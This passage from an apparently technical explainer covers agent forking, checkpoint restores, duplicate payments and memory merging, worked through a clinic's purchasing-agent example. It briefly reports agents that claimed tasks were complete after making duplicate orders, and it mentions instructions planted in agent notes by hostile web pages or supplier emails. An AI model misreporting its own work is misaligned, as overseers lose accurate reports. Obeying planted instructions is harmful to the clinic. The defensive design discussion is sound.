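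Compaction can also undermine the clinic's backup plan. If it removed the promise to S before noon, neither A nor B has it, so naming B as the backup doesn't help. If each copy compacts its context after the fork, one may lose the promise while the other keeps it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping constraints out of the summary. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any constraint to a separate list, which a program attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests. But because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss both of the clinic's obligations. The promise is in an email the agent sent to S, and the duty of confidence is in an email from the rival. The clinic would have to let the small model read those emails too, and then check what it added to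 the list, because otherwise any supplier could add rules by writing to the agent.

Where the clinic stores the list also matters. After compaction, Claude Code reloads a project's main file of standing instructions, but it summarises folder-specific instructions with the rest of the conversation.

### The clinic's handoff note, written twice

Suppose that on Thursday copy A hands its work with suppliers to a fresh agent. A might write:

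> We're comparing syringe suppliers, and S is keen to hear from us. Its rival quoted $4.50 a box against S's $5, but use discretion with that. The $3,000 order should be fine once someone looks at the approval. Some surplus gloves may need to go back.

This is pleasant to read and accurate as far as it goes. It leaves out the deadline, turns the approval into a detail and doesn't make anyone responsible for the gloves. Here are the same matters in typed fields:

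| Field | Promise | Restriction | Blocked action | Open task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Answer S | Only clinic staff and purchasing agents may know the rival's $4.50 price | Do not place the $3,000 order without a new approval | Return 36 boxes of gloves |
| Owner | You; backup: office manager | Every agent that reads this | You | Copy B, not you |
| Deadline or end | Friday, 5 pm | When the rival releases us | When the approval arrives | Friday, 5 pm |
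| Who can lift it | S | The rival | Office manager | Office manager |
| If in doubt | Alert the office manager by 3 pm Friday | Leave the price out | Place routine orders only | Ask copy B |
| Source | A's email to S | The rival's email | Approval record | Glove order |

A program can reject this note if someone leaves an owner or deadline blank. The blocked action starts with an explicit stop, which made the most difference in the repairs by Sun and colleagues. The restriction lists who may know the price. The last row lets the next writer go back to the original emails instead of summarising A's summary.

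*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for naming an owner. In its experiments, either one agent or a team of nine built software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety target and a budget that couldn't both be met. The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' did, by about 1 percentage point with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Agents in teams often ignored problems outside their assigned part. Telling every coding agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification did. An obligation like the gloves should therefore have one named owner, unlike a secret, which every agent should be responsible for keeping.

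Dividing a note into fields doesn't necessarily improve it. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, Sol scored 1.57, against 1.65 with ordinary notes. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had others take over. When a Qwen model took over, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with structured notes and 51.4% with free-form summaries. Neither experiment tested fields for promises or restrictions, but both give reason not to expect much from layout alone. The clinic should have a program copy the rows unchanged from note to note, so that no model has to rewrite them.

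If A never recognised its email to S as a promise, the note will look complete without it, and checking for blank fields won't reveal the missing row. The program that Deng and colleagues used to list unfinished work correctly recorded all 50 confirmed choices in their audit, but missed some changes that users had only implied.

The note works only if the receiving model follows it, so the clinic still needs its separate 3 pm alert in case the answer to S hasn't gone out. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The model also has to decide what counts as a breach. If S asks why it lost an order and the agent replies that another supplier was 10% cheaper, S can work out the $4.50 from its own price. A filter that searches for "$4.50" would miss this. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues had software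 delete the forbidden phrases, two outside reviewers agreed that 10 of 130 outputs still gave the secret away.

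## Preventing copies from repeating an action

A handoff note can list an order as already placed only if the agent writing the note knows about the order. A restored agent has no record of anything after its checkpoint, and after a fork, neither copy has a record of what the other does. Payments and orders missing from an agent's history still stand, so the agent may repeat them.

### How a $500 transfer becomes $1,000

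The usual safeguard against repeats is a request number, which programmers call an idempotency key. The sender attaches a new number to each payment, and the bank stores the number with the result. If the reply gets lost, the sender repeats the request with the same number. The bank finds the number in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can fail after a restore. An agent saves a checkpoint and transfers $500 to a man called Bob. It then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework, meaning the software that runs the agent, restores the checkpoint, and the agent carries on from there. With invented request numbers, the records look like this:

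| Step | Agent's history | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | $500 still to pay | No transfer |
| Transfer | Paid, request 7314 | $500, request 7314 |
| Crash and restore | $500 still to pay | $500, request 7314 |
| Transfer again | Paid, request 2086 | $500, request 7314; $500, request 2086 |

The restored agent couldn't reuse number 7314 because the number was no longer in its history, so the model wrote a new request with a new number. The bank treated the requests as two separate payments, and Bob received $1,000. An auditor would probably also see two separate payments.

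Recovery software for ordinary programs can record the random values a program used and supply the same ones when it runs again. A language model composes the whole request again and may write it differently, even at the setting that is supposed to make its output repeatable, because of rounding in the chips that run it. Unix programs that copied their random number generators had the opposite problem, because both copies produced the same number.

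### Duplicates and spent approvals in tests

Zheng, Yang and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with external actions in all of them. For example, CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Some of the reports involved frameworks that ran a step twice without a restore.

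Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested restores directly by running the model Qwen3-32B in Claude Code with a simulated bank that rejected repeated request numbers. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All 10 runs with a restore duplicated the action, and none of the 10 runs without one did.

They also tested single-use approvals. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent gets a token that proves the approval. The agent deletes the data, and then somebody restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again but no record of using it. In both trials where the server checked only the token's signature, it accepted the used token, even though the agent was now deleting a different customer's data. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

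Restoring a server from a backup can also return its list of used approvals to an earlier state. A bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, describes a single-use token that reappeared when somebody restored the database from a snapshot. The list therefore has to survive a restore of the server as well as a restore of the agent.

These experiments were small, with one model, simulated services and only two trials of a spent token under the weak check. The checkpoint was also in the worst possible place. The experiments show that the restore caused the failure, but not how often this would happen at a clinic.

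ACRFence proposes a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as request numbers and dates. If the request repeated a logged action, the program would return the old result. If the recipient or amount had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn the agent about approvals that had already been used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues hadn't built the program when they published, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a request or be tricked by a deliberately misleading one.

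### Why checking first isn't enough

To avoid repeating an action, an agent can check whether it has already happened before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how well this works within a single run, without any restore. Nine models did office tasks, such as charging customers and sending emails, through simulated services in 25,930 runs. In most runs, something went wrong with a request, such as a lost reply.

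When a request had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked and found the completed action, and they produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the models often sent another request and both arrived. This produced duplicates in 56% of runs.

Two copies can duplicate an order even when the network is working properly. If copy B checks supplier S's list of orders while copy A's order is still in transit, B will see no order and may place one itself.

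Waiting before checking helps if someone knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to the right number of actions in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to the right number in only 84%.

Request numbers worked better. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted one, the share of faulty runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and retrying a delayed request with its original number never caused a duplicate. The agents usually kept the number, presumably because their first request was still in their context. A restored agent has lost that request, so it can't be expected to reuse the number as reliably. Li recommends that the program around the model give each intended action one number and overwrite any other number the model supplies. For this to work after a restore,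 the program has to store the number somewhere the restore doesn't change.

The clinic shouldn't count on its agents to report their own duplicates. When Li's agents had produced a duplicate, they reported that the task was complete in 90% of runs. The clinic also shouldn't use software that resends failed requests without telling the model. Such software reduced the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%.

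### Why better checkpoints don't close the gap

The study of checkpoints by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, also measured what goes wrong after a restore. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, 1,735 runs in all, and restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. They counted five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's notes say a file passed its checks, but the file has reverted to an older version | 67.2% |
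| The saved parts come from different moments | The notes include a passed test, but the files date from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of staff still includes someone who has left | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently the second time | A new random sample of tests misses a fault that the old sample caught | 67.7% |
| The agent loses track of an outside action | The agent requests a second access key, and the forgotten one still works | 2.3% |

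Duplicate payments belong in the last row. The clinic can take little reassurance from that row's low figure, because most of the tasks involved local files or simulated environments and few had lasting effects elsewhere, whereas a purchasing agent has such effects all day. Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could have changed the outcome of the task, so the high figures, such as 67.7%, aren't the share of restores that did harm.

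In one demonstration, an agent running on LangGraph, a framework that saves progress after each step, paid an invoice twice under one approval. A single step included both paying the invoice and checking the receipt. The payment went through, but the receipt check failed. Since the step hadn't finished, the latest checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid.

Changing whether the agent saves before or after it acts does not fix this. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 small jobs that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each job between the two steps. When the agent acted first, 90 of the 96 restores went wrong, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, 93 went wrong, because the agent had a record of an action that had never happened and skipped it. Interruptions at exactly that moment should be rare in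 practice, but to handle them safely, the agent and the outside service have to share an identifier for the action, such as a request number.

### Numbering the approval

An agent can act twice on one approval even when the system keeps a list of used tokens. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves one $500 transfer, and the agent receives a single-use token and makes the transfer. The bank's confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks for permission again, receives a second token and repeats the transfer. Because the agent uses each token only once, the list blocks neither transfer, and the agent sends $1,000 when the user approved only $500.

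Xu and colleagues therefore attach the limit to the approval. A ledger holds one entry for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation of it. If an agent asks for permission again, it gets the existing entry instead of a new allowance. Before the request goes to the bank, the ledger marks the entry "prepared". It can do this only once per entry, even if two copies ask at the same moment. When the bank returns a receipt, the ledger marks the entry "committed".

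The program also computes the request number itself:

k = H(identifier of the ledger entry, which use this is, tool)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. After a crash, the program finds the prepared entry and sends the request again with the same k, even if the model has written something different in the meantime. In the $500 example, both attempts would carry the same number, so the bank would pay only once.

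If an agent starts another agent under the same approval, the new agent's allowance comes out of the old one's. Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept all the details on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them. It protected against repeats equally well, so the lasting record matters more than the design of the token. The bank still has to recognise repeated numbers. Otherwise, even if the ledger authorises only one transfer, resending it after a crash may pay Bob twice.

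### Checking a fork before it happens

A ledger limits how often an agent can use an approval, but it doesn't show whether the agents will still be able to finish their work within the rules after a fork or restore. The checker proposed by Zheng, Song and colleagues checks for this. In their school-laptop example, the agent may buy from supplier L or supplier R but must pay only one, and the laptop may ship only after payment.

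The record it works from, which the agent can't change, has to contain:

- the remaining steps, and the results that the school still requires
- which requests refer to the same action
- what the system has already authorised, and how far each request has got
- which version of the rules applies to a request that arrives during a fork, restore or merge

When the system copies an agent, it has to record which action each request refers to, because requests for different actions can have the same wording. Suppose the agent goes back to a checkpoint from before the school approved a laptop purchase and asks for approval again. If the request refers to the purchase the school has already approved, the system should reuse that approval. If it refers to another laptop, it needs a second approval, which the school's rules forbid.

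Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that saving everything except these links isn't enough. They construct two records with the same requests, actions and authorisations. In one, two requests refer to the same action, so the agent needs one authorisation. In the other, they refer to different actions, so the agent needs two, which is one more than the rules allow. A checker that can't see the links must give the same answer for both records, so it gets one of them wrong.

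Systems can also make the opposite mistake and treat a new attempt as a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in software already in use, where resuming an agent a second time from the same checkpoint returns the outcome of the first attempt.

### When the checker refuses

Suppose the agent asks to fork so that it can pursue L and R as alternatives. After the school approves, there are two ways to finish: pay L and ship, or pay R and ship. Both obey the rules, so the checker allows the fork. As soon as the system authorises payment to one supplier, it blocks payment to the other.

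If the school's rules excluded R, the checker would refuse the fork rather than drop R and continue with L, because the agent had asked for a choice between two suppliers. The agent can't drop R either, even though buying from L alone would break no purchasing rule. Only the school can remove R while it still requires R to be available.

The checker can also refuse when each plan would be safe alone. Zheng, Song and colleagues imagine a software team that must keep two ways to release a program available. In a normal release, someone approves the program before the agent deploys it. In an emergency, the agent deploys first and files a report afterwards. If the agent deploys first while both plans are still open, it can no longer complete a normal release in the permitted order. If the system stops it from deploying first, it can't do an emergency release.

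To detect such conflicts, the checker lists every complete sequence of actions that the rules allow:

1. approve, deploy
2. deploy, report

The checker then removes any sequence that would at some point leave an open plan with no permitted ending. It removes "deploy, report" because after "deploy" the normal release is still open but can't finish. Now no sequence on the list completes an emergency release, so the checker removes "approve, deploy" as well. The list is then empty, so the checker refuses and gives the reason for each removal. Any remaining sequences would have become the rules for what the agents could do next.

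The checker's answer can go out of date. If one copy makes a purchase while the checker is examining a fork, the record has changed and the system must check again. The system then switches every remaining request to the new rules in one step, so no request falls under a mix of old and new rules.

### What the proofs cover

Zheng, Song and colleagues proved the central results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They showed that, for a finite list of possible sequences, their checker accepts a fork, restore or merge exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. The proofs cover two forms of each operation. For example, a fork can create alternatives, only one of which will finish, or copies that both keep working. They also proved in Lean that the guarantee holds after any number of later actions, forks, restores and merges.

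The paper uses conventional mathematics to prove some other results, including that all four parts of the record are needed and that the method extends to tasks whose steps can happen in more than one order. The program took at most 54 milliseconds in tests with up to 128 possible results, but the tests used constructed cases, not the work of live agents.

The guarantee depends on demanding conditions: every action must pass through the system, nobody may tamper with the record, and someone must describe the possible actions and rules in advance. The proofs cover what the system authorises. They can't show that a bank carried out a payment exactly once, so the bank must still recognise repeated requests or let the system look up what happened.

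### The clinic's single-use approval

Suppose the office manager's system numbers the clinic's $3,000 approval as approval 17 and treats "the order under approval 17" as a single action, and both copies have tokens that allow an order of this size. After the fork, the system links any order either copy places under the approval to that action.

| What happens after noon | What the record contains | Result |
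|---|---|---|
| A orders $3,000 of syringes | Approval 17, unused | The order goes through |
| B requests the same order | A's order under approval 17 | B gets A's confirmation, and S gets no second order |
| B requests $3,000 of dressings | A's order under approval 17 | The system refuses, and B needs a new approval |
| The clinic restores A from noon, and A orders the syringes again | A's order under approval 17 | A gets its earlier confirmation |

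The system records the authorisation before it sends the order, so it handles B's request correctly even while A's order is in transit. Checking S's order list during that time would have misled B. If A stops before ordering anything, B can use the approval. Under the rule in Agent libOS, a limited permission stays with the original, so B would have had to ask for a new approval.

If the clinic wants another $3,000 of syringes, the office manager can issue approval 18, and the new number distinguishes the second order from the first. A program that compared only the content of the orders, as ACRFence would after a restore, might mistake the second order for a repeat.

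For this, the clinic can use a table with one row per approval instead of the whole checker, as long as the ordering system reads and updates the row in a single step and restoring the agents can't change it. The checker becomes worthwhile when a task has several stages and the clinic has to keep open more than one way of finishing it.

Neither one covers an order that bypasses the ordering system. A is allowed to email suppliers, so after a restore it could email S to order the syringes again. The clinic should tell S to accept orders only through the ordering system.

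## Merging the memories of copies

The record of approvals stops copies A and B from using approval 17 twice, but it doesn't combine what they have learned. Suppose both keep working until the following week, when the clinic decides that one agent is enough. By then each copy has its own notes on orders, prices and promises, and somebody has to turn them into one set. (Merging the conversations themselves would be less useful. Laid end to end, they would describe the same week twice and soon be long enough to need summarising.)

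The simplest method is to keep the most recently saved version of each item. Of the $6,000 left at the fork, A has spent $2,900 on one order under approval 17, and B has spent $1,500 on three smaller orders. A's notes give the balance as $3,100 and B's as $4,500. This method would keep whichever figure was saved later, but both are wrong because the clinic has $1,600 left after both copies' spending.

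### Three ways to combine two versions

A three-way merge compares both versions with their common ancestor, which here is the agent's notes at the moment of the fork. If only one copy changed an item, the merge takes that change. If the copies changed it differently, the merge reports a conflict. Suppose the old notes listed S's syringes at $5 a box. If A changed this to $4.80 and B left it alone, the merged price is $4.80. For a running total, the merge can apply both changes to the ancestor:

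$6,000 − $2,900 − $1,500 = $1,600.

Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of code, merges text in this way. It would report the balance as a conflict, because it compares lines of text and has no rule for adding up spending. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) stored agents' lessons in git and merged the memories of two agents. Git reported conflicts when they planted contradictory lessons, whereas simply joining the two memories kept both lessons without warning.

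Three-way merging can lose promises. If summarising removed the promise to S from A's notes, and B's notes still contain it unchanged, the merge treats the missing line as a deliberate deletion and removes the promise. A promise should therefore stay in the notes until somebody records that the agent has kept it or that the creditor has released the agent.

A version vector shows whether one version of an item includes the changes in another. It has a counter for each copy, and a copy raises its own counter whenever it changes the item. If A has changed S's delivery time twice since the fork and B has changed it once, without seeing each other's changes, their vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Each vector has one counter higher than the other's, so the copies worked independently and their changes may conflict. If B had received A's changes before making its own, its vector would be (2, 1),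 and its version could safely replace A's. The time of the last save doesn't distinguish these two cases.

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, stores data so that merging gives the same result in any order, however often somebody repeats it. A simple example is a counter with a separate entry for each copy's spending. The merge takes the higher figure in each column:

| | A's spending | B's spending | Total |
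|---|---|---|---|
| A's notes | $2,900 | $0 | $2,900 |
| B's notes | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Merged | $2,900 | $1,500 | $4,400 |

This again leaves $1,600, and merging a second time changes nothing. Refunds need a separate counter, because the merge ignores any decrease. Merging also can't prevent overspending. If each copy had spent $4,000, the merge would show the clinic $2,000 over budget, but only after the copies had spent the money.

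Version vectors and CRDTs both require each copy to have its own identifier. If A and B both recorded their spending under the old identifier, the merge would take the higher of $2,900 and $1,500 and show $3,100 left, which is the mistake the merge was supposed to prevent. B therefore needs its new identifier before either copy writes anything.

### A rule for each kind of item

The clinic needs different rules for different items:

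| Item | A's notes | B's notes | Rule | Merged notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending since the fork | $2,900 | $1,500 | Add it up, by order number | $4,400 spent, $1,600 left |
| Glove order from before the fork | 40 boxes | 40 boxes | Count each order number once | 40 boxes |
| Approval 17 | Used | Unused | Used wins | Used |
| New promises | Send S a forecast by Wednesday | Return another supplier's samples by Thursday | Keep both | Both promises |
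| Old promise to answer S | Kept on Friday | Still open | A recorded ending closes it | Kept |
| Permission to order from the rival | Withdrawn on Monday | Still valid | Revocation wins | Withdrawn |
| Rival's quote | Confidential | Confidential | Keep every restriction | Confidential |
| S's delivery time | 3 days, from S's email | 5 days, from an online chat with no transcript | Keep both, with sources | Both, marked as a conflict |

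Without order numbers, joining the two lists would show two glove orders totaling 80 boxes. Orders that a copy has drafted but not sent need the checks for pending actions described earlier.

The two copies may have made incompatible promises. For example, A may have promised S the clinic's next syringe order while B promised the same order to someone else. Merging doesn't release the clinic from either promise, so the merged notes should contain both, and the office manager should hear about the conflict straight away. If the clinic merges the notes but keeps both copies running, it also has to name an owner for each promise, as before.

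Giving revocations precedence is the safer default, since B may not have heard about Monday's decision. But if the office manager restores the permission on Tuesday, the rule will keep it withdrawn, so the manager has to issue a new permission with a new number, as with approval 18. The merge must also check who made the revocation, or any supplier could cancel the clinic's permissions by email.

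### What to do with conflicting facts

Several systems published in 2026 address disagreements like the one about S's delivery time. They differ mainly in whether they choose a winner.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) stores every claim and every retraction as a separate entry that is never edited. To merge two memories, it combines all their entries, then removes retracted claims and groups incompatible ones into an explicit conflict. In the paper's example, one branch of an agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March. A planner may pick one date to use, but both stay in the memory.

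When a StateFuse retraction applies to a particular value, such as "S charges $5", it suppresses every matching claim, including ones that arrive later. This stops B's outdated notes from bringing back an old price. But if S went back to charging $5, the system would also suppress the new, correct claim unless it included a date.

In Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, the receiving agent's software checks each incoming claim against the claims it already has, in this order:

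1. Reject the claim if it is stale or somebody has withdrawn it.
2. Insert it if nothing in the memory is similar.
3. Record a conflict if a small language model finds that it contradicts the closest existing claim.
4. Merge it if it means the same thing and applies in the same setting.
5. Otherwise, relate it to the closest claim with a link.

The setting matters because identical sentences can be about different things. MELD does not merge a European rule on storing customer data with an American one, even when their wording is the same. At the clinic, "$5 a box" might refer to boxes of 50 in A's notes and boxes of 100 in B's.

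MELD also gives each claim a status, which can only move from active to deprecated, overruled and finally revoked. When two memories contain different statuses for the same claim, MELD keeps the one further along that scale. If someone without authority over the claim tries to change its status, the system records the change but doesn't apply it.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a winner when claims conflict. Fixed rules catch mechanical conflicts, such as two plans for the same time slot, and a language model judges the rest. The winning claim becomes "confirmed", and the losing claim stays in the memory as "contested" or "superseded".

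The Conflict Resolution Tracer, which Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) describe in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses no language model. It scores each claim by averaging three numbers between 0 and 1, for how recent the claim is, how good its evidence is, and how reliable its source has been on that subject. By default, the recency score halves every 24 hours. A relevant document scores 0.75 for evidence and an agent's bare statement 0.30. A source with no track record scores 0.50 for reliability. Suppose A's note about the delivery time is a day old and B's is new:

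A's three days: (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.583

B's five days: (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.600

The gap is below the threshold of 0.05, so the program keeps the existing claim active and stores the other as a pending alternative. If the program had simply kept the last write, it would have replaced a claim backed by an email with an unsupported one.

| System | What it does with a conflict | Main result | Tested on |
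|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse | Keeps both claims and marks the conflict | All 50 tasks succeeded after a chance to check facts, against 60% when the memory kept one value | Benchmark questions and synthetic tasks |
| MELD | Links the claims as contradictory and leaves the choice to someone with authority | Statuses agreed after 30 of 30 network splits, against 11 of 30 with last write wins | Separately filled memories, and replicas cut off from each other |
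| LatticeMind | Confirms the stronger claim and keeps the weaker one | 97% correct on 75 questions with conflicting sources, against 63% for a single agent | Agents sharing a memory |
| Conflict Resolution Tracer | Picks the higher score, or keeps both if the scores are close | Wrong overwrites fell from 12.2% to 3.9% of decided cases in one test and from 23.3% to 12.7% in another | Conflicting claims in a shared memory |

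Keeping both claims can also reduce the number of correct answers, which the table doesn't show. Volkov and colleagues also tried StateFuse on 282 questions with conflicting facts. When it had to choose an answer, it got 275 right and 7 wrong, about as many as a memory that kept only the latest fact, because the latest fact was usually correct. When it could decline to answer, it got 183 right and 6 wrong, which is 92 fewer correct answers and one fewer wrong answer. A plain list of all the conflicting values did as well as StateFuse on these questions and on the 50 tasks.

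The Conflict Resolution Tracer was similarly cautious. In the test where wrong overwrites fell to 3.9%, it settled 21% of cases, while the last-write-wins rule settled 89%. This caution makes sense for a purchasing agent only when acting on the wrong fact would be expensive. The agent can ask S about the delivery time.

LatticeMind's 97% comes from only one model and 75 questions. When Zhou and colleagues had LatticeMind track the history of real software projects, it scored 0.51, while an ordinary summary scored 0.61.

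The order of merging can matter too. Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 claims in 200 different orders. Each claim ended up with the same status in every order, but the links between claims formed 177 different networks, and searches of the memory returned different results. Merging A's notes into B's might therefore produce a memory that works differently from one made by merging B's into A's.

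Another rule is to give the clinic's own records priority. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Memories Are Equal*, treat a team's records as authoritative and revise individual members' notes to match, while keeping the original text. This works well for decisions, such as a ban on a supplier, but less well for observations. If the clinic's stock list shows 100 boxes but a nurse has just counted 60 at B's request, the list is probably wrong.

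### Conflicts that disappear before the merge

All these systems need to have access to both conflicting claims. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, studied how often that happens when a lead agent divides documents among workers and combines their reports. In 11 tasks where agents review a company's legal documents, they changed some figures to create 73 contradictions. Three models each did the tasks twice, either as a single agent or with the lead required to delegate all the reading.

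| | Single agent | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 13.2% |

Delegation helped the agents find more of the evidence, but workers left most of it out of their reports. A worker who has seen only one of two conflicting figures has no reason to think it important. When one worker read both figures, the final report flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same conflicts. When different workers read them, the final report flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent.

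The best result, 24.2%, came when the lead could choose whether to delegate and could read documents itself. The version that required delegation changed several things at once, including what the lead could read, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the evidence. The results still suggest fairly clearly that the clinic should merge A's and B's full notes. If each agent instead writes a summary for a third to merge, both summaries may leave out a disagreement about S's delivery time.

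*RSIAgent* (2026) avoids summaries. Several runs start from the same snapshot of memory and can't see each other's work. When all have finished, the agents update the shared memory one at a time, each starting from the latest version with its own work still in context. At the clinic, A would add its notes first. B would then read them with its own evidence still in context, so it would see both delivery times.

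This is also the closest any of these systems comes to merging the memories of forked agents. None of the four systems in the earlier table was tested on forks, and the workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues started with separate documents. Forked copies should be easier to merge in one respect, because they inherit identically worded notes from a common ancestor. But they also inherit its mistakes. If the old agent recorded a wrong price, both copies will have it, and a system that counts agreement as evidence may take the second copy as confirmation of the first. The merge should treat notes from before the fork as coming from a single source.

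### Remembering what another copy did

Merged notes can also mislead an agent about its own past. B's notes might include "I ordered dressings from S on Monday". If the clinic copies that line into A's notes and shuts B down, A will have a first-person record of an order it never placed.

In 1970 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a kind of memory that allows for this, which he called quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an event if she seems to remember it, somebody really experienced it, and that experience caused her apparent memory in the normal way. Ordinary memory also requires that she be the one who had the experience. Parfit used the idea in his paper on fission, where both people who wake up quasi-remember the original person's life. It helped him answer the old objection that explaining personal identity through memory is circular, because people can remember only their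 own experiences.

Parfit's later book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes Jane, who agrees to have some of Paul's memories copied into her brain. She seems to remember seeing a church across the water in Venice, where she has never been. Because she knows about the operation, she can conclude that Paul saw it. Critics such as Gareth Evans and John McDowell object that memory presents the past as one's own, so Jane's apparent memory would be an illusion she has to correct.

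Either way, Jane needs to know about the operation, and the merged agent needs to know about the merge. *Position* (2025) argues that for a language model, stored memory is "just another form of context". According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), whether an agent attributes a memory to itself depends on how its model uses the text, which both training and the surrounding program affect. If the text begins with "I", the model has little reason to suspect that another copy wrote it. Unlike Jane's brain, though, the notes are easy to edit. The clinic can replace "I" with a label:

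- Original agent, before the fork: ordered 40 boxes of gloves.
- Copy A: ordered $2,900 of syringes under approval 17.
- Copy B: placed three orders for dressings, $1,500 in total.

These labels affect how much the agent should trust its notes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent should treat what it observed differently from what an untrusted agent told it. B is as capable an observer as A, but may have read a supplier's misleading website.

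They matter even more if something goes wrong. Suppose the clinic discovers in March that it paid twice the usual price for dressings. If the merged agent answers "I ordered them", the clinic may search A's records, find nothing, and lower A's spending limit even though A's own orders were fine. Once a merge has turned the copies' orders into "I placed four orders", nobody can tell from the notes which copy placed which.

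The program that stores the notes should write the labels, since a model could get them wrong. The Conflict Resolution Tracer adds the source and time itself and rejects any claim in which an agent has tried to fill in those fields. MELD as tested would be less useful here because all its agents sign with a shared key, so a signature shows that a claim came from the group but not which agent sent it. A and B therefore need separate keys for signing notes as well as for placing orders.

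### Discarding a copy's memory instead

The clinic could avoid all this by deleting B's memory. Wang and Zheng chose to discard the losing branches partly to avoid the complexity of merging. Their original agent pauses while its branches work, so the winner's changes have nothing to conflict with. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) lets an agent work on a branch of its database and then either merge the branch or drop it. Dropping it restores the database to its state before the fork.

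Dropping a branch is sensible when a copy has only been trying something out, but B has been dealing with suppliers. If the clinic deleted B's memory, three orders would arrive that the remaining agent didn't know about, and nobody would return the samples by Thursday.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes a compromise in which a branch writes a closing message when it finishes its task, and the program removes the rest of the branch's history from the context. This keeps the context short, but the message can leave out a promise, just as a handoff note can.

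However, B's experience may be less useful than it seems. Shekar and colleagues tested whether lessons from earlier problems help a model with new ones. With 40 science questions, storing the lessons in git seemed to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, but with 98 questions the gain shrank to 1 point. On 500 maths problems, no kind of memory reliably helped. Memory did raise accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points when a stored problem was nearly identical to the new one. Purchasing is repetitive, so B's notes on particular products could well be useful, but its general reasoning about how to compare suppliers probably isn't worth keeping. Shekar and colleagues haven't tested whether merging two agents' memories improves accuracy.

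Merging can also do harm. If a hostile web page planted an instruction in B's notes, merging would pass it on. If the clinic had forked B from a point before the rival's quote so that B could negotiate freely with S, adding A's notes to B's would give B the price it was not supposed to have.

The clinic should merge selectively. It should carry over B's orders, promises, restrictions and revocations in full, along with facts likely to be useful again, and leave out B's drafts and reasoning. It should also keep B's complete record in an archive that the merged agent doesn't normally read. In *L3M* (2026), retiring an agent removes its authority immediately, while deleting its memory is a separate, later step. The clinic can therefore cancel B's credentials on the day of the merge and keep the archive until nobody is likely to dispute B's orders.

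## Tracing an action to a copy and to someone liable

An archived order under the clinic's old agent identifier could have come from the original agent before noon or from copy A afterwards, because A kept the identifier. An investigator needs a record of the fork to find out which. The supplier who wants to be paid may not care, since under present law it would seek payment from the person or company behind the agent. But the clinic needs to know which copy to restrict, and a court may need to know who set that copy up.

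### What a lineage record must contain

A lineage record shows which agent is a copy of which, when the fork took place and what authority each copy received. To separate the original's acts from those of A and B, it needs at least:

- the time of the fork, and the last event that both copies have in their histories
- who ordered the fork
- a separate label for the original, A and B, even if suppliers see the same identifier for two of them
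- the model, instructions, keys, permissions and money that each copy started with
- for each action, who asked for it, when the model requested it, when the system sent it, and the result
- every later restore, merge or shutdown

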